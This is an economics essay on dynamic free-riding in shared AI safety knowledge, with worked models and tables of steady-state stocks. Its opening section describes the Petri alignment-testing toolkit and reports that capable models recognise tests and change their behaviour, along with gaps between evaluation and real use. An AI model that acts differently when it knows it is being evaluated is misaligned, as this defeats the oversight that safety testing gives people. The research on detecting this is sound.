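# Dynamic free-riding in accumulating stocks of AI safety knowledge

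## What does it mean to call AI safety knowledge a public good that accumulates?

Dynamic free-riding can arise when several actors voluntarily pay for something that they all share and that lasts. An actor that counts only its own share of the benefit contributes too little, which economists call free-riding. If the shared thing also lasts, the actor has a further reason to hold back, because what it adds today may lead the others to add less tomorrow. Economists have studied this for several decades, mostly for pollution, public works and common resources. AI safety knowledge consists of the findings, methods and tools that make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. It seems at first sight to fit the same pattern, because it costs money to produce, others can often use it for free, and it stays useful for some time.

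One example is Petri, an open-source toolbox of alignment tests that the AI developer Anthropic released in October 2025. The tests check a language model for tendencies such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests. One AI model, the auditor, places the tested model in simulated situations, and another, the judge, scores the transcripts. Petri can test any large language model, including those of Anthropic's rivals. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, made Petri a major part of its testing for whether models would sabotage AI research. In 2026 Anthropic handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

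A public good is one that an actor can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop others from using. Petri is an example, because the Institute can run it without depriving anyone else of it, and Anthropic cannot easily stop a rival from running it too. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, contrast public goods with club goods such as academic journals, which many people can read but a publisher can restrict, and with common goods such as ocean fish, which anyone can catch but which are then unavailable to others. They expect companies and governments to underinvest in safety because each can benefit from the others' spending without sharing the cost. Safety work fits the definition imperfectly, since skilled staff and computing power, for instance, are ordinary private goods, but the theory starts by assuming a pure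 public good.

Blomquist and colleagues also point out that shared testing tools, unlike a natural commons, are human-made and need active maintenance. Petri needed such maintenance within months. A behavioural test is informative only while the model behaves as it would in ordinary use, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that many capable models recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. Anthropic rewrote old scenarios to make them more realistic, added a filter that sends implausible steps back to the auditor, and wrote 70 new scenarios, bringing the total to 181. On Anthropic's own Claude models, the rewriting and the filter together cut the rate of test recognition by a median of 47.3%, leaving much of the problem unsolved.

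Test results can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was meant to measure changed the results substantially. A score that no longer predicts behaviour loses some of its value, whether it is too high or too low. Neither source gives a yearly rate of loss, so any figure for it is an assumption.

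### The stock and how it changes

The models compress all this into a single number, the stock S, which is the amount of useful safety knowledge that exists at a given time. That is a drastic simplification, since it puts a theorem, a test suite and a trained auditor on one scale. The depreciation rate d is the fraction of the stock that loses its value in each period, here a year. It is presumably low for a basic finding about how models work and higher for safety infrastructure, the shared test suites, software, institutions and trained staff that need upkeep. If n actors contribute amounts x₁ to xₙ, then

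next year's S = (1 − d) × this year's S + (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ).

*The Free Rider Problem* (Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey, 2012) builds its analysis on this rule. Suppose that S is 10, d is 0.2 and three developers add 1 unit each. Eight units survive, so the new stock is 11. If the developers keep adding 3 units a year in total, the stock rises to 11.8 the next year and then climbs ever more slowly towards a steady state of 15, where annual depreciation (0.2 × 15 = 3) equals annual contributions.

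A developer cannot take back a method it has published, just as nobody can turn a finished bridge back into money. Economists call such contributions irreversible. For some other goods, contributions can be negative, as when someone cuts down trees in a forest that anyone may log.

### The static game

In the simplest version, everyone chooses once and the stock is used for a single period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are three developers. Each gains 2√S from a stock of S, whoever contributed it, and pays 1 for every unit it contributes itself. Because of the square root, each extra unit of knowledge helps, but less than the one before.

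A developer deciding whether to add a little more to the stock S compares its own extra gain, 1/√S per unit, with the cost of 1 per unit. The gain exceeds the cost until S reaches 1, so developers contribute up to that point and then stop. A single developer with no others around would make the same comparison, so 1 is also the stand-alone level.

The efficient stock maximises the sum of all payoffs. An extra unit benefits all three developers, so its combined benefit is 3/√S, which equals its cost of 1 when S reaches 9. Self-interested developers therefore supply one ninth of the efficient stock. If the three split the costs equally, each ends up with 2 − 1/3, or about 1.67, at the self-interested level and 6 − 3 = 3 at the efficient one, so all of them would prefer the efficient level. But at S = 9, a developer that cuts its contribution by one unit saves 1 and loses only about 0.34 in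 benefit, so a voluntary agreement to contribute 3 each would be hard to sustain.

A developer's comparison depends only on S, not on how many other developers there are. Ten developers would therefore also stop at a total of 1, each contributing a tenth instead of a third as with three developers, while the efficient level would rise from 9 to 100. Battaglini and colleagues state the general result for games of this type: the equilibrium total equals what each actor would choose alone, regardless of the number of actors.

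The same reasoning applies if a government forces one developer to contribute 2/3 instead of the 1/3 it would have chosen. If the other two changed nothing, the stock would be 4/3, and at that level their last units would cost them more than they bring in. They therefore cut back from 1/3 to 1/6 each, and the stock returns to 1. The order shifts part of the cost from two developers to the third but adds no safety knowledge. A requirement increases the stock only if it exceeds the whole stand-alone level. For example, an order to contribute 4 would produce a stock of 4, with the other two contributing nothing.

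Something like this offset happens with real tools, though it need not be harmful. The AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* describes the uptake of Inspect, a testing toolkit that the Institute made public in May 2024. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, dropped its own testing framework after trying Inspect for three months, citing "features which would take us months to build ourselves". A public contribution replaced a private one, but Apollo may well have put the time it saved into new tests, and more than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's code. The static game leaves out such further contributions because it assumes that an actor that does less safety work keeps the money it saves.

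The exact offset also depends on the assumptions. If each further unit costs a developer more than the last, the others cut back by less than the forced increase. If one developer values the stock more than the rest, it alone contributes: with a gain of 4√S it would build a stock of 4, and the two with gains of 2√S would add nothing. Blomquist and colleagues raise a possibility of this kind for great powers, which might pay for some safety measures whatever others do. The one-ninth figure depends on how benefits grow with S. If they grew with the logarithm of S, three developers would reach a third of the efficient level.

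### Adding time

If the stock of knowledge lasts, a contribution also brings benefits in later years, and its value today depends on how much an actor cares about those years. The discount factor δ is the weight the actor gives to a benefit one year away, relative to the same benefit today. The discount rate r expresses this preference as a percentage, with δ = 1/(1 + r). A patient actor has δ near 1 and r near 0.

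Durability makes knowledge cheaper to hold. A unit contributed today costs 1, but a fraction 1 − d of it survives, which saves paying for that much next year, and the saving is worth δ(1 − d) today. The real cost of having one more unit for one year is therefore

c = 1 − δ(1 − d).

An actor on its own adds to the stock until its yearly gain from another unit equals c. The efficient level for the group is where everyone's yearly gains from another unit add up to c. Battaglini and colleagues derive both conditions. Setting δ = 0 or d = 1 makes c equal to 1 and reduces the model to the static game.

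Now suppose that the three developers have δ = 0.9 and that a sixth of the stock loses its value each year. Then the cost c is 0.25, the stand-alone level is 16 and the efficient level is 144. Keeping the stock at 144 takes 24 units of new work a year. If half the stock lost its value each year, the two levels would drop to about 3.3 and 30. The efficient level is nine times the stand-alone level in every case, as in the static game, because when benefits follow a square root, a change in c changes both levels by the same proportion.

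The behavior of several self-interested actors over time is harder to work out, and it depends on the kind of strategy they use. A committed plan is a schedule of contributions fixed in advance. For example, a developer funds ten safety researchers a year until 2035, whatever anyone else publishes. A stock-dependent strategy sets contributions by the current size of the stock. A developer using one might spend heavily while the available tests are poor and cut back once good ones exist. The difference matters because when a developer uses a stock-dependent strategy, others can influence its later contributions by adding to the stock.

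A Markov perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each actor, that depend only on the current stock and from which nobody gains by deviating, whatever that stock is. This is demanding because it must hold even at stocks the group never expects to reach. Because contributions depend only on the stock, the definition also excludes some familiar ways of sustaining cooperation, such as punishing a particular developer for having shirked last year. Battaglini and colleagues defend this restriction for large groups of anonymous contributors, but their argument is weaker for a handful of AI companies that watch one another closely.

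### What counts as worse than static

The useful measure of underprovision is the steady-state stock as a share of the efficient level. Comparing stocks alone would be misleading because durability also raises the efficient level. In the example, when knowledge becomes durable, the stand-alone level rises from 1 to 16 and the efficient level from 9 to 144. Underprovision is more severe than in the static game if the share is lower than the static share, which is 11% with three developers and square-root benefits. In the durable case, a steady-state stock of 9 would be 6% of the efficient level, so underprovision would be more severe even though the stock is far larger than the static game's 1. A stock of 36 would be 25% of the efficient level, so underprovision would be less severe.

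Much of the literature makes a different comparison, between strategies that respond to the current stock and plans committed to in advance. It goes back to Fershtman and Nitzan's *Dynamic voluntary provision of public goods* (1991), which found that free-riding gets worse when contributions depend on the total that everyone can observe, because each contributor can then free-ride on the others' future contributions as well as their present ones. This result isolates the effect of reacting to the stock, since time, durability and the number of actors are the same in both cases.

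In the three-developer example, the two benchmarks coincide. If the others' plans are fixed, a developer adds to the stock only while its own yearly gain from another unit exceeds c, which is no longer true once the stock reaches 16. Committed plans therefore lead to one ninth of the efficient level, the same share as in the static game. The match is less exact under other assumptions about costs, but the connection is general. Itaya and Shimomura (2001) interpret the steady state of the dynamic game as a static game in which each actor holds a belief about how the others will respond to its contribution. The ordinary static game is the case in which everyone expects no response.

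Neither benchmark measures how fast the stock grows. In the model of Battaglini and colleagues, a planner acting for the whole group would put every available resource into the public good until the stock reached the efficient level, which would happen in finite time. If the three developers together had 30 units a year to contribute, this would take nine years starting from zero. In most of the equilibria that Battaglini and colleagues describe, self-interested actors get closer to their steady state but never reach it, because each year's contributions close only part of the remaining gap. Two groups heading for the same steady state can therefore have very different amounts of safety knowledge in year five.

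## Why can expected future contributions by others reduce contributions now?

A developer gets less from its spending on safety research if it expects rivals to cut back as the stock of knowledge grows, because part of that spending only replaces work the rivals would have funded later. Fershtman and Nitzan's *Dynamic voluntary provision of public goods* models this effect as a game with an exact solution, which shows how large the effect is and what it depends on.

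### The game

Contributions flow in continuously instead of arriving once a year. If actor i contributes at the rate uᵢ, then

rate of change of S = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ − dS.

All n actors have the same payoff per year,

aS − bS²/2 − uᵢ²/2,

and discount later payoffs at the rate r. The first two terms are the gain from the stock. One more unit of S raises the yearly gain by a − bS, so a is the value of the very first unit and b measures how quickly further units lose value. Once S reaches a/b, more knowledge is worth nothing to anyone.

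The last term is the cost of contributing. An extra unit costs more the faster the actor is already contributing, as when a company has to hire many safety researchers in a hurry. In the earlier examples, every unit cost 1. Rising costs give each actor a reason to spread its contributions over time, and they let three actors build a given stock more cheaply than one. Dockner and Nishimura note in *Private Investment of a Public Project?* that Fershtman and Nitzan solved the game twice, once for committed plans and once for stock-dependent strategies that are linear, meaning that each extra unit of stock changes a contribution by the same amount.

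### Deriving the three steady states

In a steady state, total contributions just replace depreciation, so nu = dS and each actor contributes u = dS/n. The cost of an actor's last unit is also u. The three cases differ in how much that last unit is worth.

Take committed plans first. A unit contributed today raises the actor's gain by a − bS per year. The unit wears away at the rate d and the actor discounts at the rate r, so the present value of the unit is (a − bS)/(r + d). Setting this equal to dS/n and solving for S gives

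committed plans: S = na / [d(r + d) + nb].

A planner acting for the whole group counts the gain to all n actors, so the unit is worth n(a − bS)/(r + d). The same steps give

efficient level: S = n²a / [d(r + d) + n²b].

Now let the actors use stock-dependent strategies of the form u = k − cS. The letter c now stands for the cutback, in place of the holding cost of the earlier example: for every extra unit of stock, each actor contributes c less per year. If one actor adds a unit, the other n − 1 together contribute (n − 1)c less per year than they otherwise would. From the point of view of the actor that paid for it, the unit wears away at the rate d + (n − 1)c, partly because knowledge goes out of date and partly because the others stop replacing it. Its present value falls to (a − bS)/(r + d + (n − 1)c), and

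stock-dependent strategies: S = na / [d(r + d + (n − 1)c) + nb].

The actor will itself contribute less later, but this does not change the value of the unit. Its future cutbacks save it money but reduce the stock, and at the margin these two effects cancel because the actor is already contributing at the rate that is best for it.

The term (n − 1)c appears alongside r in the formula and acts like extra discounting. Even a perfectly patient actor behaves impatiently towards the shared stock, because it expects the others to offset part of its contribution by contributing less themselves.

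The size of c has to come from the game itself, since the others' cutbacks must be their own best choices. Let V(S) be the present value of everything an actor will gain, net of costs, starting from the stock S. An actor contributes until the cost of its last unit equals the value of that unit, so u = V′(S), the slope of V. The return on V over a short time must equal the current payoff plus the change in V as the stock moves:

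rV = aS − bS²/2 − u²/2 + V′ × (nu − dS).

Putting V′ in place of u turns the right-hand side into aS − bS²/2 + (n − ½)(V′)² − dSV′. Since V′ = k − cS, both sides are quadratic in S, and they can agree at every stock only if the coefficients of S² match. That requires

(2n − 1)c² + (2d + r)c − b = 0.

One root is positive and the other negative. Under the negative root, actors increase their contributions so quickly as the stock grows that the stock diverges from its steady state, so only the positive root remains. Matching the coefficients of S gives k = a/[r + d + (2n − 1)c].

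Two published solutions agree with this algebra. *Markov interactions in a class of dynamic games* (Figuières, 2004) solves a more general game in which two actors each build their own stock. When only the sum of the two stocks matters to them, its formulas reduce to the three levels above with n = 2. *A Dynamic Analysis of Climate Change Mitigation with Endogenous Number of Contributors* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2019) solves the reverse case, in which countries cut emissions to reduce a shared stock of pollution. Its formula for how strongly each country reacts to the stock is the same c for any number of contributors.

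All of this assumes linear strategies, which Colombo and colleagues use because they are easy to solve. Nonlinear strategies can lead to better outcomes, as Jaakkola and Wagener (2026) show for climate policy in *Markov-Perfect Equilibria in Differential Games*.

### A worked example

Suppose there are three developers, with r = 0.05, d = 0.15, a = 1 and b = 0.06. These values are invented to give round results. The equation for c becomes 5c² + 0.35c − 0.06 = 0, so c = 0.08, and k is about 1.67. Each developer therefore contributes at a rate of about 1.67 − 0.08S.

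The efficient stock is 9/0.57, or 15.8. Committed plans lead to a stock of 3/0.21, or 14.3, which is 9.5% below the efficient level. Stock-dependent strategies lead to 3/0.234, or 12.8, which is 19% below it. Developers' reaction to the stock therefore doubles the shortfall.

The extra discounting (n − 1)c is 0.16, so developers with committed plans would end up at the same 12.8 if their discount rate were 21% instead of 5%. At any given stock, the extra discounting also reduces the value of a contributed unit by 44%, because that value is divided by 0.36 instead of 0.20. Each developer therefore behaves as if the others would cancel 44% of whatever it adds.

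That reading comes from Itaya and Shimomura's *A Dynamic Conjectural Variations Model in the Private Provision of Public Goods*. In the static models that economists had long used, a contributor's conjecture, or belief about how the others will respond, looked arbitrary because nobody can respond in a game played only once. Itaya and Shimomura derive the conjecture from the dynamic game. In the example, it is an offset of 44%, determined entirely by r, d, b and n. The offset (n − 1)c/(r + d + (n − 1)c) is always below 100%, so contributing never becomes pointless in this game.

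The next table repeats the calculation for larger groups, leaving the other numbers unchanged.

| Developers | Efficient stock | Committed plans | Stock-dependent strategies | Shortfall, committed | Shortfall, stock-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.8 | 14.3 | 12.8 | 9.5% | 19% |
| 6 | 16.4 | 15.4 | 13.8 | 6% | 16% |
| 12 | 16.6 | 16.0 | 14.6 | 4% | 12% |

Both shortfalls shrink as the group grows, because more developers share a cost that rises steeply for each of them, while additions to the stock beyond a/b = 16.7 bring no benefit. But the shortfall with committed plans shrinks faster. With twelve developers, the shortfall is more than three times as large when developers react to the stock as when they commit to plans.

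Payoffs fall by less than the stock does. If the three developers start from nothing, each developer's payoff is about 2% lower than under the efficient plan when everyone is committed, and about 6% lower when everyone reacts to the stock. Payoffs fall by less because the missing units are the least valuable ones, close to the point where more knowledge is worth nothing.

### When the effect is zero, small or large

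If b = 0, every further unit of knowledge is worth a, regardless of the stock's size. A developer then has no reason to contribute less when the stock is larger, so c is zero and the two kinds of strategy lead to the same steady state. Figuières proves more generally that the two outcomes coincide whenever one actor's stock does not affect what another gains from adding to its own. If a larger stock makes the others' additions more valuable, the reaction changes sign and raises contributions.

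Dynamic free-riding arises because safety knowledge has diminishing returns. When the stock is already large, the next piece is less urgent. Neither the stock's durability nor its visibility to everyone is enough on its own to cause free-riding.

Static free-riding remains when b = 0. In the example, each developer would contribute at a constant rate of 5 and the stock would settle at 100, while the efficient level would be 300. This is a shortfall of 67%, and dynamic free-riding adds nothing to it. With b = 0.03, the efficient stock is 30. Developers reach 25 with committed plans and 22.2 with stock-dependent strategies, so dynamic free-riding raises the shortfall from 17% to 26%. In this game, the dynamic effect is weakest where static free-riding is worst. A field in which safety research still has constant returns could therefore be badly underfunded without any dynamic free-riding.

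How bad can the effect get? Dividing the committed steady state by the stock-dependent one gives

1 + d(n − 1)c / [d(r + d) + nb].

With the example's values of n, r and d, this ratio is at most about 1.13 for any b, so reacting to the stock reduces it by no more than 11% relative to the committed-plan stock. If all the numbers vary, including the number of actors, the ratio is at most 1.21, which is still a fairly modest loss of about 17%.

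The ceiling depends on the cost function, though. Under uᵢ²/2 the first unit costs almost nothing, so every developer always contributes something. Real safety work is costly from the first hour, which Figuières's formulas allow for by adding a constant cost per unit. With a constant cost of 1 on top of the rising cost, the example's efficient stock is 14.7. Committed plans lead to a stock of 11.4, a shortfall of 22%, and stock-dependent strategies lead to 8.2, a shortfall of 44%. A single developer working alone would maintain a stock of 8.9, more than the three developers together maintain under stock-dependent strategies.

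The others' reaction lowers the value of a contributed unit but not its cost. When a large part of that cost is constant, a fall in value pushes the developer much closer to the point where contributing is not worthwhile. Whether dynamic free-riding is a minor correction or a serious problem therefore depends largely on how the cost of safety work rises with its pace, and Fershtman and Nitzan chose their quadratic form for convenience.

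If knowledge never depreciates (d = 0), as with a finding that stays true forever, all three formulas give S = a/b, so free-riding causes no long-run shortfall and only delays accumulation. With the example's original costs and other parameter values, the group gets halfway to the final stock in about 1.0 years under the efficient plan, 1.7 years under committed plans and 2.2 years when the developers react to the stock.

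### Does the ranking hold when actors can also save?

Players in Fershtman and Nitzan's game cannot save money for later. In Marsiliani and Renström's *Privately Provided Public Goods in a Dynamic Economy* (2010), people divide their income between private consumption, a public good and savings. Private wealth accumulates in this model but the public good does not last, so a stock-dependent strategy depends on how much wealth everyone holds.

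Here, people instead free-ride on others' future contributions by saving less. If one person saves more, the others expect that person to pay for more of the public good later, so they consume more and contribute less. Each person foresees this and saves a little less than they would under a committed plan, so that the others will pay for more of the public good. Because everyone does this, the economy ends up with less capital and provides less of the public good.

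The argument depends on whether private consumption is a normal good, which people buy more of as they grow richer, or an inferior good, which they buy less of. Marsiliani and Renström find that when private consumption and the public good are both normal, steady-state provision is lower with stock-dependent strategies than with committed plans. When private consumption is inferior, the ranking reverses, because one person's extra wealth then leads the others to consume less and contribute more. Everyone therefore has a reason to save more than under a committed plan.

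The proof assumes that each person predicts the others' reactions by comparing one steady state with a slightly different one. Itaya and Shimomura call these predictions steady-state conjectures. The result is therefore weaker than a full solution of the game, in which the predictions would have to be correct along the whole path.

Private consumption is normal if, as people have more of the public good, they value an additional unit of it less relative to private consumption. When the two kinds of benefit are simply added together, as the gains and costs are in Fershtman and Nitzan's payoffs, this condition is equivalent to diminishing returns from the public good, or b > 0. In both models, the ranking depends on whether others contribute less when they see that more has accumulated.

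Private consumption could in theory be an inferior good, but plausible examples are hard to find. For AI developers, the analogue of private consumption would be everything a developer buys other than safety research, including the computing power for its next model. The ranking would reverse only if developers spent less on all of this as they grew richer.

### Larger groups

In the static game, adding actors leaves total contributions unchanged with a constant cost and increases them with rising costs. In the dynamic game, adding actors can also reduce them.

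In Marsiliani and Renström's model with savings, when people commit to plans, a larger population provides more of the public good as long as the good is normal, although the total approaches a limit. When their strategies depend on the stock, each person's saving affects the behaviour of more people as the population grows, so the incentive to hold back gets stronger. In one solved example, total provision rises until the population reaches (1 − α)/α and then falls, where α is the exponent on capital in the production function. Provision peaks at two people if α is one third, a common textbook value, and at nine if α is 0.1.

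In Marsiliani and Renström's economy, the public good can be scarcer in a large group even though everyone ends up contributing the same amount. People with little capital live mostly on wages, and by saving more they push wages up, so differences in wealth disappear over time. In static models with unequal wealth, by contrast, the number of contributors shrinks as the population grows, until only the richest person pays.

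Colombo and colleagues find something similar for pollution. In their model, some countries (the contributors) cut emissions and the rest do not. Starting from a single contributor, adding more can raise the long-run stock of pollution. This happens when countries produce little to begin with, so that giving up output hurts more. Each contributor then greatly reduces its own effort in response to the efforts of others. They also prove that this cannot happen in the static version of their model, where adding a contributor always lowers pollution. The results differ because contributors in the dynamic version expect others to clean up more later if the stock is larger.

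In Fershtman and Nitzan's game, adding a developer can also lower the total stock for some values, though only slightly. Suppose b is raised to 0.3 in the three-developer example, so that returns diminish much faster, and costs are returned to their original values. One developer alone then maintains a stock of 3.03. When developers react to the stock, two maintain 2.99, three maintain 3.02 and four maintain 3.05. Two developers with committed plans would maintain 3.17. Adding the second developer lowers the total whenever c, calculated for two actors, exceeds r + d, which means that the other developer's reaction offsets a contributed unit faster than depreciation and discounting combined.

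These dependencies also make free-riding harder to correct. *Dynamic Voluntary Provision of Public Goods and Optimal Steady‐State Subsidies* (Yanase, 2006) finds that the subsidy needed to reach the efficient steady state follows a simple rule when contributors commit to their plans in advance, but depends in complicated ways on the details of the economy when they adjust their contributions to the current stock.

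## Is the dynamic outcome always worse than the static one?

The dynamic outcome is not always worse than the static one. The game usually has many equilibria besides the linear one worked out above. Wirl (1996), in *Dynamic voluntary provision of public goods: Extension to nonlinear strategies*, kept Fershtman and Nitzan's payoffs but also allowed nonlinear strategies. This adds other equilibria, and the linear one has the lowest welfare of them all. Wirl did not solve for the new strategies, so the paper leaves open where the stock would end up.

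### Why nonlinear rules exist

In Fershtman and Nitzan's game, an actor contributes at the rate u = V′(S). Differentiating the earlier equation for V and putting u in place of V′ gives

slope of u = [(r + d)u − a + bS] / [(2n − 1)u − dS].

If the contribution rate is known at one level of the stock, this equation determines how the rate changes with the stock. The game doesn't determine that initial rate, so each choice of it gives a different candidate rule, including the linear one.

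Let s be the slope of a rule at its steady state. The equation then gives

S = na / [d(r + d − (n − 1)s) + nb],

which is the earlier formula with s in place of −c. If s is positive, the others contribute more when the stock is larger, so a contributed unit is worth more than under committed plans. There is a limit to this. If s exceeds d/n, the extra contributions that a unit triggers outweigh its depreciation, and the stock runs away from the steady state. At s = d/n the three-developer example has a stock of 15.4. Committed plans led to 14.3, the linear rule to 12.8, and the efficient stock was 15.8. Smooth nonlinear rules could therefore close most of the gap, if they are equilibria at all.

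That last condition is restrictive, because many candidate rules break down at some stock, where their slope becomes infinite. Rowat's *Non-linear strategies in a linear quadratic differential game* (2007) gives a condition under which two players have a continuum of nonlinear equilibria, and finds that the condition is easier to meet when players are more patient. In the notation used here, the condition is (r + d)(2r + d) < b. With the earlier example's values but only two developers, the left side is 0.05 and b is 0.06, so the condition holds. At a discount rate of 10% instead of 5%, it fails.

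Rowat and most later authors write about the reverse case, pollution. The algebra is the same if the pollution level stands for the gap between the knowledge stock and a/b, except for limits on how much anyone can emit or cut.

Jaakkola and Wagener study the pollution version and let strategies jump at particular stocks. This repairs many of the rules that break down and lets them describe every symmetric equilibrium with finitely many jumps. Among those with continuous payoffs, the linear equilibrium gives the lowest payoff from every starting stock. In their climate example with five equal powers, the linear equilibrium achieves a little more than half of the gain from full cooperation over ignoring the damage, while the best equilibria achieve 80% to 100% of it.

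The better equilibria depend on a threshold. In one, all five powers emit heavily until the atmosphere holds 0.6 trillion tonnes of carbon, then cut their emissions sharply to keep it at that level. If the stock rises above the threshold, everyone emits more and it drifts towards 3.7 trillion tonnes. Nobody wants to set off that drift, so everyone keeps emissions low. The equivalent for safety research would be a group of developers who maintain a shared set of tests as long as it is complete, but all let it decay once gaps appear.

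Some equilibria are worse than the linear one from bad starting points. Jaakkola and Wagener call these miscoordination traps. Each country does best to emit heavily because the others emit so much that it could not bring pollution down even by stopping completely.

### Indifference and the range of steady states

Battaglini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with different costs. In their model, each contributed unit costs 1, as in the first examples, and an actor's benefit from the stock can be any increasing function with diminishing returns. Because the cost per unit is constant, an actor can be indifferent between contributing a little more and a little less over a whole range of stocks.

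Whether it is indifferent depends on what the others do next year. Suppose that an actor adds one more unit this year, and that next year's stock is then higher by m. If nobody reacts, m is 1 − d, the part of the unit that survives. If the others cut back, m is lower. The extra unit pays off in three ways:

- The actor gets the unit's benefit this year.
- Next year's stock is higher by m. Under indifference each unit of stock is worth exactly its cost, so this is worth m.
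- The group contributes 1 − d − m less next year, and the actor saves its share, (1 − d − m)/n.

The unit cost 1, so the actor is indifferent when

its benefit this year = 1 − δ[m + (1 − d − m)/n].

When the stock is low, one more unit brings a large benefit, so actors are indifferent about adding it only if they expect others to offset most of it. When the stock is high, the unit brings little benefit, and actors are indifferent only if they expect others to preserve it or even add to it. This condition determines the reaction m at every stock but not the level of contributions. An indifferent actor is willing to contribute whatever amount the equilibrium specifies, so a family of contribution rules is consistent with self-interest.

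When contributions are reversible, so that actors can also withdraw from the stock, Battaglini and colleagues find that every value of m from 0 to 1 gives a possible steady state. (If m were above 1, a small disturbance would grow from year to year.) The marginal benefit at a steady state therefore ranges from 1 − δ(1 − d)/n, at the lowest stock, to 1 − δ(1 − d/n), at the highest. The stand-alone stock, where the marginal benefit is 1 − δ(1 − d), always falls between these two stocks. The efficient stock, where the marginal benefit is [1 − δ(1 − d)]/n, is larger than both as long as actors discount the future and knowledge depreciates less than fully.

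This example has three developers with the benefit 2√S, a discount factor of 0.95 and a depreciation rate of 10%. These are again invented values. The marginal benefit is 1/√S, which gives the following stocks.

| Steady state | Next year's stock per extra unit (m) | Marginal benefit | Stock | Share of efficient level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0 | 0.715 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Stand-alone | 0.9 | 0.145 | 48 | 11% |
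| Highest | 1 | 0.082 | 150 | 35% |
| Efficient | 1.05 | 0.048 | 428 | 100% |

The static game predicts 11% of the efficient level. The dynamic game predicts anything from 0.5% to 35%, so its outcome can be about 24 times lower than the static one or about three times higher. Fershtman and Nitzan's effect also occurs in this model, and Battaglini and colleagues show that it does not depend on linear rules or quadratic payoffs, but it is only one possible outcome. Actors can sustain a stock above the stand-alone level only if they expect the others to contribute more when the stock is larger.

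Welfare falls short of its efficient level by less than the stock does. At the steady state, after paying for its part of the upkeep, each developer gains 2.7 a year at the lowest stock, 12.2 at the stand-alone level, 19.5 at the highest and 27.1 at the efficient one. The highest equilibrium gives 72% of the efficient yearly payoff with 35% of the efficient stock.

The stock also takes a very long time to reach the highest steady state, because m is close to 1 near that state and the remaining gap hardly shrinks from one year to the next. Starting from nothing, the three developers would have a stock of about 17 after one year, pass the stand-alone level in the seventh year and reach 60 in the tenth. After fifty years they would have a little over 100. A group in the best equilibrium could therefore look badly underfunded for decades.

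Adding developers widens the range of steady states in both directions. With ten developers instead of three, the lowest steady state falls from 2.0 to 1.2 and the highest rises from 150 to 282. The efficient stock rises much more, to about 4,760, so even the highest steady state is only 6% of it, compared with 1% in the static game.

These results apply to equilibria in which a larger stock this year never means a smaller one next year. Battaglini and colleagues also find equilibria without that property, where the stock overshoots, falls back and settles below the lowest level in the table. The stock can also cycle forever under further conditions.

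### When nobody can take a contribution back

A developer cannot unpublish a method, so the reversible case is the wrong one for most safety knowledge. Irreversibility matters even though nobody withdraws anything in the equilibria above, where the stock only grows towards its steady state. Actors decide what to contribute partly by considering what would happen at stocks the group never reaches, and that depends on whether they could withdraw contributions there.

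Keeping the stock at the steady state of 2 takes 0.2 units of new work a year. If one developer unexpectedly added 0.1 units, the others could offset it by doing less of that work. If it added 5 units, the others could stop contributing altogether and most of the addition would still be there the next year. The developer would have gained lasting knowledge, which at this stock is worth far more than it costs. It would therefore want to make the large addition, and 2 would no longer be a steady state. In the reversible case, 2 remains a steady state only because everyone expects the others to remove the surplus.

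If actors know that others cannot draw the stock down once it passes some level, they also have more reason to contribute when it is just below that level. The same reasoning then applies at each lower level. *Dynamic Free Riding with Irreversible Investments* (Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey, 2014) shows that as depreciation approaches zero, this reasoning leaves a single steady state.

With a depreciation rate well above zero, the improvement is smaller. The working paper constructs an equilibrium that exists under irreversibility for any depreciation rate, in which contributions decline as the stock grows and reach zero exactly at the stand-alone level. With the values used here, its steady state is about 17, which is far above 2 but only 4% of the efficient level, compared with 11% in the static game. The equilibrium at 150 also survives, because its contributions stay positive until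 the stock is well past 150. Irreversibility therefore rules out the near-total collapse, but a group can still do worse than the static game predicts.

The next table repeats the calculation for lower depreciation rates, with everything else unchanged.

| Depreciation rate | Efficient stock | Lowest share, reversible | Share in the constructed irreversible equilibrium | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
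| 10% | 428 | 0.5% | 4% | 35% |
| 1% | 2,542 | 0.08% | 6% | 14% |
| 0 | 3,600 | 0.06% | 11% | 11% |

As depreciation falls, the values in the two right-hand columns converge to the static share. Without depreciation, the surviving steady state is exactly the stand-alone level, so irreversibility removes dynamic free-riding from the steady state but leaves the full static shortfall.

### Why patience helps, and when it does not

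Battaglini and colleagues prove that the highest steady state approaches the efficient level as actors become more patient. The reason is easier to see with the discount rate r in place of the discount factor. Apart from a common factor δ, the marginal benefit is

- r + d at the stand-alone level,
- r + d/n at the highest steady state,
- (r + d)/n at the efficient level.

An actor on its own pays both the interest r on the money it spent on a unit and the unit's upkeep d. In the highest equilibrium, the group maintains whatever stock it has, so an actor that adds a unit pays all of the interest but only a share of the upkeep. At the efficient level, each actor counts only its share of both costs. The highest equilibrium therefore falls below the efficient level because the buyer's interest cost isn't shared, and for very patient actors that cost is negligible compared with the upkeep.

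With benefits of 2√S, the highest steady state as a share of the efficient level is

[(r + d)/(nr + d)]².

The share depends only on the number of actors, n, and the ratio of the depreciation rate, d, to the discount rate, r. If d is much larger than r, the share approaches 100%. In the example, it rises from 35% to 71% when the discount factor goes from 0.95 to 0.99, and to 96% at 0.999. If d is much smaller than r, the share approaches the static result, 1/n². When d is zero, there is no upkeep to split, and with three actors the share does not rise above one ninth, however patient they are.

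So the order in which one takes the limits matters. Battaglini and colleagues conclude that with irreversible contributions, every stable steady state is approximately efficient if actors are patient enough and depreciation is low enough. This is right for marginal benefit, because with d near zero, marginal benefit is about r in equilibrium and about r/n at the efficient level, and both approach zero as r does. But with square-root benefits, both stocks grow without bound as r falls, and the equilibrium stock stays at one ninth of the efficient one. The conclusion would also hold for the stocks if marginal benefit reached zero at some finite stock, since both would then approach that level.

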